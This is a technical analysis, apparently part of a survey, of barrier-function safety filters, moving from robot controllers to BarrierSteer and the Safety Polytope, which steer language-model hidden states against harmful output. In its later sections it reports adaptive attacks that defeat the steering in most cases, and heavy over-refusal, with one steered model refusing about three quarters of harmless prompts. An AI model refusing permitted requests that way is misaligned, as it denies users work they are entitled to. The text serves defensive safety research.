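A poorly chosen decay rate makes a filter cautious even when its safe set is as large as possible. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) train two networks together, one that controls the robot and one that sets the decay rate at each state. A final layer, which replaces the QP at run time, checks the controller's output against all the barrier conditions and input limits. If the output violates any of them, the layer computes a list of candidate inputs on the edges of the permitted set and picks the permitted one nearest to the original output.

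As with the variable decay rates in the previous section, each safe set remains forward invariant as long as the constraints are compatible.

In the main simulation, a robot with $x' = u$ must reach a goal among three polygonal obstacles, with each velocity component between $-1$ and $1$. Each obstacle has one barrier, a smooth maximum over its edges with $\kappa = 10$ and the full buffer. The filter enforces the three barriers separately. Performance loss is the mean squared difference between the filtered and nominal inputs. Results for the trained networks are averages over five random seeds.

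| Controller | Cost | Violations in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| QP, fixed $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1,095 | 0% |
| QP, variable rate based on 0.1 | 574 | 0% |
| QP, fixed $\alpha = 10$ | 379 | 0% |
| QP, variable rate based on 10 | 379 | 0% |
| Network with a penalty for violations | 19 million | 2.67% |
| Network with learned rate and final layer | 226 | 0% |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the plain QP was so cautious that the robot never reached its goal. The learned rate cut the cost by 40% compared with the better fixed setting, but its standard deviation across seeds was 95. Zhao and colleagues also tried only two fixed rates, so a better-tuned one might close part of the gap. The new controller processed the test set in 11.3 seconds, while the QP with $\alpha = 10$ took 13.6 seconds.

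The joint training may also help against deadlocks. In one example, the jointly trained controller avoided a gap between obstacles. A network trained with penalties and given a safety filter afterwards headed into the gap, and the filter intervened too late to keep it from getting stuck. Zhao and colleagues say networks with a filter added this way get stuck more often, but they give no rates.

The barriers in this simulation came from the known shapes of the obstacles, so the result does not show how the method performs when learned barriers contain errors. The network that sets the decay rate has no upper limit on its output, so on a digital controller it would need the cap from the previous section.

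## Worked case: steering a language model with fourteen learned constraints

BarrierSteer applies the methods described so far to the hidden states of a language model. Tran and colleagues tested it in two settings. For HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, they trained four barriers together and measured both how often attacks succeeded and how much ordinary ability the model lost. In the WildGuardMix experiment from the first section, they trained the fourteen barriers separately and combined them at run time on the open-weight model Qwen2-1.5B. This second experiment is closer to the problem of combining separately learned constraints, but it measured only harmful output.

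### Labels on hidden states

To label hidden states, Tran and colleagues have the model answer a training prompt and use a language-model classifier to judge whether the answer is harmful. They then give every token's hidden state at layer 20 the label of the whole answer. In the WildGuardMix experiment, 320 training prompts per category yielded 131,072 labelled states for each barrier. The share of unsafe states ranges from 12.5% for copyright to 51% for cyberattacks.

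These labels are coarse, because the innocuous opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe. The training prompts are harmful requests, so the safe states come from answers in which the model refused or said nothing harmful. A barrier trained on this data may learn to treat any helpful answer as a sign of harm. Because the same classifier scores the final results, any harm it misses is absent from both the training labels and the reported rates.

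The Safety Polytope (SaP), the linear predecessor from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, labels only the hidden state at the last token. The label is more accurate for that state because the model has processed the whole text by then. But SaP then steers at every token, including early ones whose hidden states may be unlike any in its training data.

### The two loss functions

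With $[z]_+ = \max(z, 0)$, BarrierSteer minimises

$$\sum_{\text{safe}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} [-b_k(h)]_+ \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unsafe}} \left[\min_k b_k(h) + \varepsilon\right]_+ .$$

The first term penalises every negative barrier at a safe state. The second penalises each unsafe state unless at least one barrier is at or below $-\varepsilon$. Suppose four barriers have the values 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.2 at an unsafe state, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The penalty is 0.3, and training lowers only the fourth barrier, because the penalty depends only on the smallest value. Different barriers can therefore specialise in different kinds of harm.

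In the fourteen-barrier experiment, each training run has only one barrier, so taking the minimum has no effect and the loss is an ordinary classifier loss. No term in it requires the fourteen barriers to accept at least one state in common.

SaP's loss has almost the same form. A linear layer followed by a ReLU turns the hidden state into a feature vector $z$, and each barrier is $b_k = \xi_k - \varphi_k^\top z$. For a margin $m$, the main terms are

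$$\sum_{\text{safe}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} [m - b_k]_+ \;+\; \sum_{\text{unsafe}} [m + b_j]_+ ,$$

where $j$ is the constraint to which SaP assigns the unsafe example. Further terms keep the features sparse and the weights small. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* also describes an entropy term that spreads the unsafe examples more evenly across the constraints. Unlike BarrierSteer, SaP requires a margin on the safe side as well.

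The constraints are linear in $z$ but not in the hidden state, because of the ReLU. A test for whether a polytope is empty can find points that the network never computes. This risk is large in the version that Tran and colleagues ran on Qwen2-1.5B, where $z$ has 16,384 components and the hidden state has only 1,536, so most values of $z$ correspond to no hidden state.

Flat constraints also classify less accurately than a nonlinear network with the same number of parameters. On the three models tested in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, the polytope classified 91.2%, 90.8% and 84.0% of the test examples correctly, while the network classified 97.3%, 92.9% and 87.6% correctly.

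### The update at each token

With the assumed dynamics $h' = u$ and one unit of time per token, the procedure is:

1. Compute the hidden state $h_t$ at layer 20 and evaluate every barrier there.
2. If no barrier is negative, leave the state unchanged.
3. Otherwise, take the model's own movement, $u_{\text{nom}} = h_t - h_{t-1}$, as the nominal input and compute a filtered input $u^*$.
4. Replace $h_t$ with $h_{t-1} + u^*$, and let the remaining layers produce the next token.

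Tran and colleagues compare three ways of computing $u^*$. The full QP enforces one condition per barrier. The "Top-2" rule enforces only the conditions of the two most violated barriers, for which an explicit solution exists. The third rule merges all the barriers with a smooth minimum $B$ and uses the explicit formula for one constraint. Since $h_{t-1} + u_{\text{nom}} = h_t$, that formula adds a correction to the state the model computed:

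$$h_t \;\leftarrow\; h_t + \max(0, \eta)\,\frac{\nabla B}{\|\nabla B\|^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the shortfall from the first section, computed for $B$.

SaP searches for a nearby hidden state that satisfies the constraints, rather than computing one from an explicit formula. It measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes. In the comparison by Tran and colleagues, the search takes 100 gradient steps whenever SaP classifies a state as unsafe.

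In step 2, BarrierSteer checks the individual barriers, not $B$, so it leaves a state unchanged when all fourteen barriers are positive, even if $B$ is negative. This matters for the emptiness question below.

### From continuous time to one token

Tran and colleagues prove a safety theorem for the smooth minimum. In an earlier version of the paper, they claimed that a state starting in the joint safe set would stay there forever. The proof relied on $B \ge 0$ throughout the joint safe set, but $B$ can be negative where every barrier is positive. In the current version, they state the result for the merged set and describe it as local. The update preserves $B \ge 0$, or shrinks the violation exponentially if $B$ is negative.

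This still leaves a gap between continuous time and a finite step. The proof shows that $\nabla B^\top u^* \ge -\alpha B$ at the state $h$ before the update. It then concludes that $B \ge e^{-\alpha} B(h)$ at the state after it. The comparison argument requires the condition to hold at every point in between, but the controller computes $u^*$ once and takes the whole step. If the second derivative of $B$ in any direction is at least $-M$ along the step, the update guarantees only

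$$B(h + u^*) \ \ge\ (1 - \alpha)\,B(h) - \tfrac{1}{2} M \|u^*\|^2 .$$

For a single flat barrier, $M$ is zero, and with $\alpha = 1$ one step brings a violated barrier back to at least zero. For a curved barrier, a step can leave the safe set even though it satisfies the condition. Suppose $b(x) = 1 - \|x\|^2$, so the safe set is a disc of radius 1. The state is $(0.5, 0)$ and the nominal input is $(0, 1)$. The gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so $b' = 0$ and the condition holds for every $\alpha$. After the step, the state is $(0.5, 1)$ and $b = -0.25$. In continuous time, the controller would have changed the direction of motion before the state reached the edge.

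The smooth minimum adds its own curvature, because its second derivative contains the $-\kappa$ term derived earlier. In the HarmBench experiments, $\kappa$ is 100, so $M$ can be large wherever two barriers are almost tied.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one update need not bring the state into the safe set.

The transformer architecture creates a further problem for invariance over many tokens. An edit after layer 20 changes only the later layers' computations. When the model processes the next token, the first 20 layers attend only to what those layers computed for earlier tokens, which the edit did not change. The edit can therefore influence the next hidden state at layer 20 only by changing which token the model outputs. The controller thus corrects each state separately, whereas $h' = u$ assumes that it moves one state along a continuous path.

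### Fourteen barriers trained separately

Each of the fourteen WildGuardMix categories contributed 400 prompts, 320 for training and 80 for testing, for a total of 1,120 test prompts. The decay rate was $\alpha = 1$ throughout. Tran and colleagues repeated the experiment with linear barriers, which apply a single flat boundary directly to the hidden state. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

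| Enforcement rule | Neural barriers | Linear barriers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.77 | 22.77 |
| Single barrier, average of 14 | 4.74 | – |
| Two most violated barriers | 10.60 | 12.44 |
| QP with all 14 conditions | 1.82 | 8.87 |
| Smooth minimum, $\kappa = 0.01$ | 0.86 | 2.89 |

The neural barriers reduced the number of harmful answers from 255 to about 20 with the QP and about 10 with the smooth minimum. The earlier version of the paper reported the same rate, 1.82%, for the smooth minimum as for the QP, so the smooth minimum's advantage appeared only in the revision.

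The single barriers did surprisingly well, with an average harmful-answer rate of 4.74%. If each one had prevented harmful answers only in its own category, the average would have been $22.77 \times 13/14 \approx 21.1\%$. Even the weakest single barrier, for toxic language, reached 6.61%. Each barrier must therefore respond to something that most harmful answers share. Tran and colleagues say that single barriers "slightly reduce" harm outside their own category, which understates the effect. Because the fourteen constraints largely overlap, the experiment provides less evidence about combining constraints that detect different things.

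Ten of the fourteen single barriers have a reported spread of 0.00 across five runs. Five retrained networks would be unlikely to produce exactly the same rate, so these results may come from fewer than five independent runs.

The Top-2 rule has access to all fourteen barriers, yet it allowed more than twice as much harmful output as an average single barrier. Tran and colleagues suggest that the rule cannot account for interactions between overlapping boundaries. The earlier robot example shows how this can happen: the robot zigzagged into a corner because its filter enforced only the nearest surface. Similarly, if the two most violated barriers change from token to token, the corrections can keep changing direction. The barriers also lack a common scale, which may contribute, since a network with a wide range of outputs will be among the two lowest more often than its importance justifies.

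### Is the merged set empty?

By the earlier calculation, the merged set for the fourteen barriers is empty unless their average value reaches about 264 somewhere. In the HarmBench experiments, with $K = 4$ and $\kappa = 100$, the corresponding threshold $\ln K/\kappa$ is only 0.014, which the barriers can easily reach.

Tran and colleagues do not report the range of the barriers' outputs, so we have to judge whether the average reaches 264 from the training method and the architecture. The loss does not push the average that high, because the penalty on a safe state is zero for any barrier value of 0 or more.

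The architecture also makes such values unlikely. The last hidden layer of each network has 256 components. Layer normalisation rescales them to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the vector has length 16, and the GELU activation that follows never increases a component's size. The output is therefore at most $16\,\|w\|$ plus a constant, where $w$ is the weight vector of the output layer. Reaching 264 would require $\|w\| \ge 16.5$, or a typical weight of about 1. Standard starting weights for a layer of this width have a typical size of 0.036, so they would have to grow almost thirtyfold. Training can also enlarge the normalisation layer's own scale factors, so this calculation does not completely rule out large outputs.

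The merged set in the fourteen-barrier experiment is therefore very probably empty. In that case, $B$ is negative at every state, and the half of the theorem about staying in the merged set never applies. The other half, about shrinking the violation, still applies, but it describes progress towards an empty set. Logging the largest average barrier value over the test states would settle whether the merged set is empty.

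An empty merged set does not make BarrierSteer steer at every token, because it intervenes only when an individual barrier is negative. But it greatly increases the size of the correction. Suppose that one barrier is at $-1$ and the other thirteen are at 1, and ignore the nominal movement. With $\alpha = 1$, the QP requires the violated barrier to rise by 1. The smooth minimum at this state is

$$B \approx \frac{13 - 1}{14} - 264 \approx -263,$$

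so the merged condition requires a rise of 263. If all the gradients are equal, the correction is 263 times as long as the QP's.

### A wider mix of gradients or a stronger push

The harmful rate depends strongly on $\kappa$. The second column of the table gives the average barrier value that the merged set requires. With $\alpha = 1$, this is also the rise in $B$ that the filter requires at a state where all fourteen barriers are zero and the nominal movement leaves $B$ unchanged. The third column shows how much more weight the lower of two barriers gets if their values differ by 1.

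| $\kappa$ | $\ln 14/\kappa$ | Weight ratio | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 264 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 26.4 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 13.2 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.72 | 4.26 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 7.39 | 7.71 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 22,026 | 8.48 |
| 50 | 0.05 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 7.59 |

The smooth minimum works best when $\kappa$ is small, even though it then approximates the true minimum least accurately. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the gradients, since a small $\kappa$ takes all the categories into account, while a large one follows only the lowest barrier. But a small $\kappa$ also makes the filter push much harder, and the sweep changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

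Comparing the QP with the filter at a large $\kappa$ supports the mix of gradients as the explanation, since neither adds a significant extra push. With $\alpha = 1$, both require, to a first approximation, only that violated barriers return to zero. The QP imposes this on all fourteen barriers and has a harmful rate of 1.82%. At $\kappa = 50$, the filter imposes it on the lowest barrier and has a harmful rate of 7.59%, so considering every constraint makes a large difference.

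The results with linear barriers are evidence for the stronger push. Linear barriers have no curvature, so with $\alpha = 1$ one QP step makes all fourteen non-negative, provided that the conditions are compatible and are evaluated at the state where the step starts. Yet 8.87% of the answers were still harmful, compared with 2.89% for the smooth minimum, which used the same classifiers. Returning the state to the edge of the joint safe set was evidently not enough, and moving it further inside probably helped.

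SaP shows a similar pattern. Tran and colleagues varied its penalty for violated constraints from 1 to 20 on Gemma-2-9B, a larger open-weight model, and the success rate of attacks stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. They conclude that flat constraints are the limiting factor. But this penalty is zero once the state satisfies the constraints, so raising it does not push the state deeper into the safe region. SaP stopping too close to the boundary would explain the result equally well.

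Both explanations therefore have support. For the neural barriers, most of the improvement comes from considering all the constraints, since the QP already achieves 1.82% without the extra push. For the linear barriers, the push seems to matter more.

Between $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the required rise shrinks by a factor of ten, but the harmful rate hardly changes. One possible reason is that the model normalises the hidden state before the next layer uses it. Once the correction is much longer than the original state, lengthening it further barely changes the normalised state. The text may also be incoherent by then, and a classifier for harmful content would normally label incoherent text as harmless.

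One test would keep $\kappa = 0.01$ for the gradient but add $\ln 14/\kappa$ to $B$ in the barrier condition. This removes the extra push and leaves the mix of gradients unchanged. If the harmful rate stayed below 1%, the mix would be the main cause of the low rate. The shifted barrier would no longer guarantee that every rule holds, but an empty merged set does not guarantee that either. Without such a test, $\kappa = 0.2$ is a better starting point than 0.01, because it allows only about three more harmful answers in 1,120 and requires a push one twentieth as large.

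### Computing time

Tran and colleagues measured the extra time per token on one H200 graphics processor, processing one text at a time. The table gives milliseconds.

| Barriers | Smooth minimum | Two most violated | QP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 6.78 | 25.09 |
| 12 | 2.42 | 16.35 | 35.13 |
| 20 | 3.53 | 22.97 | 55.45 |
| 60 | 8.84 | 29.19 | 274.77 |

With 60 barriers, the smooth minimum is about 31 times faster than the QP. Most of the QP's time goes into computing the gradients (241.60 ms), while solving the program takes only 29.49 ms. The implementation seems inefficient, because the Top-2 rule computes two gradients in 1.26 ms, and at that speed 60 gradients would take about 38 ms. The QP would then take roughly 70 ms, which is still slow, but keeping the constraints separate probably takes much less time than the table suggests.

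The four-barrier timings match those of the smallest networks in a separate test, which had 0.8 million parameters in total. With four networks of the size used in the safety experiments, the smooth minimum took 2.40 ms and the QP took 33.77 ms. Fourteen networks of that size have about 83 million parameters, or 5.5% of the language model's 1.5 billion.

Generating complete answers to one set of HarmBench prompts with Qwen2-1.5B took 35.27 seconds without steering, 39.44 seconds with BarrierSteer's smooth minimum and 102.05 seconds with SaP. BarrierSteer added 12% to the running time, while SaP nearly tripled it.

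### Over-refusal and lost ability

Tran and colleagues report no measure of usefulness for the fourteen-barrier setting. The closest evidence comes from their HarmBench experiments, which used the same model with four barriers merged at $\kappa = 100$. They measured over-refusal as the share of 250 harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark that the model refused. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adaptive attacks were tuned against the steered model. All figures are percentages.

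| $\alpha$ | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 56.80 | 28.00 | 55.72 | 13.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 24.80 | 29.44 | 55.65 | 12.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 12.67 | 60.13 | 50.24 | 12.36 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.67 | 76.93 | 37.80 | 7.25 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the setting used in the fourteen-barrier experiment, the model refused about three quarters of the harmless prompts. Its MMLU score was 37.80%, compared with 55.69% without steering and 25% for random guessing.

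With BarrierSteer, the GSM8K score fell from 24.94% without steering to about 13%, even at the weakest setting. SaP and two simpler steering methods scored almost the same, between 12.4% and 13.1%, so the drop probably comes from something the steering experiments had in common rather than from BarrierSteer's barriers.

The fourteen-barrier controller could be even more disruptive. It has more barriers that can raise a false alarm, and a single wrong correction can alter the rest of the answer. Its corrections are also much larger. With four barriers and $\kappa = 100$, smoothing adds at most 0.014 to the required rise at $\alpha = 1$, compared with about 264 for the fourteen-barrier controller.

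An experiment on Gemma-2-9B shows that heavy smoothing alone can make a model less useful. With four barriers and $\alpha = 0.2$, reducing $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 lowered the MMLU score from 71.04% to 44.28%, although every setting stopped all the standard attacks. At $\kappa = 1$, smoothing adds at most $0.2 \ln 4 \approx 0.28$ to the required rise. The fourteen-barrier setting adds almost a thousand times as much. This comparison is rough because the two models' barriers may have different scales, but the fourteen-barrier model's harmful rate of 0.86% is not evidence that it remained useful.

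Running the fourteen-barrier controller on XSTest and MMLU would answer the question directly. According to the paper, the XSTest evaluation usually takes less than ten minutes, and the MMLU and GSM8K tests take between one and three hours.

### Standard and adaptive attacks

The next table covers all four models in the HarmBench experiments, with four barriers and $\kappa = 100$. The decay rate is 0.01 for Qwen2-1.5B and 0.1 for the others. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of standard attacks that succeed.

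| Model | Unsteered | SaP | BarrierSteer | BarrierSteer, adaptive attacks | BarrierSteer, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 53.00 | 32.00 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 23.91 | 0.83 | 19.60 | 20.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06 | 6.88 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 43.36 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 5.35 | 0.66 | 24.80 | 29.44 |

BarrierSteer stops far more of the standard attacks than SaP does. The barriers' training and test prompts do not overlap, so the result is not due to memorised requests. BarrierSteer also benefits from computing the correction from the current state, not just from detecting unsafe states. On Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues used the learned barrier to trigger two methods that steer in a fixed direction. Attacks still succeeded in 18.17% and 12.50% of cases, compared with none under BarrierSteer.

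Adaptive attacks succeeded much more often. On Gemma-2-9B, their success rates were between 53% and 73% at every decay rate from 0.001 to 1, and increasing $\alpha$ did not reliably lower them. A success rate of zero on standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that the controller can resist attacks tuned against it.

Stronger steering is not a reliable fix on the other models either. On Ministral-8B, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the adaptive rate from 19.60% to 11.33%, but it also raised over-refusal from 20.96% to 68.27% and lowered the GSM8K score from 62.55% to 10.29%. These figures are averages over training runs that varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 percentage points for over-refusal and 15 for GSM8K. A designer would therefore have to test the specific barriers they plan to deploy, because a setting that works with barriers from one training run can severely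 degrade the model with barriers from another.

Tran and colleagues do not consider the method ready for production. Their tests cover open-weight models with at most about nine billion parameters, and applying the method to a frontier model would require access to its hidden states. They also note that adding a correction to a hidden state can change its length, which may harm the model. They suggest combining the barriers with updates that preserve the length. Such updates would be especially relevant in the fourteen-barrier setting, where the corrections are very long.

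As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the fourteen-barrier experiment. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, published in July 2026, builds on SaP, but it is about classifying hidden states and does not test whether several barriers can steer a model together.
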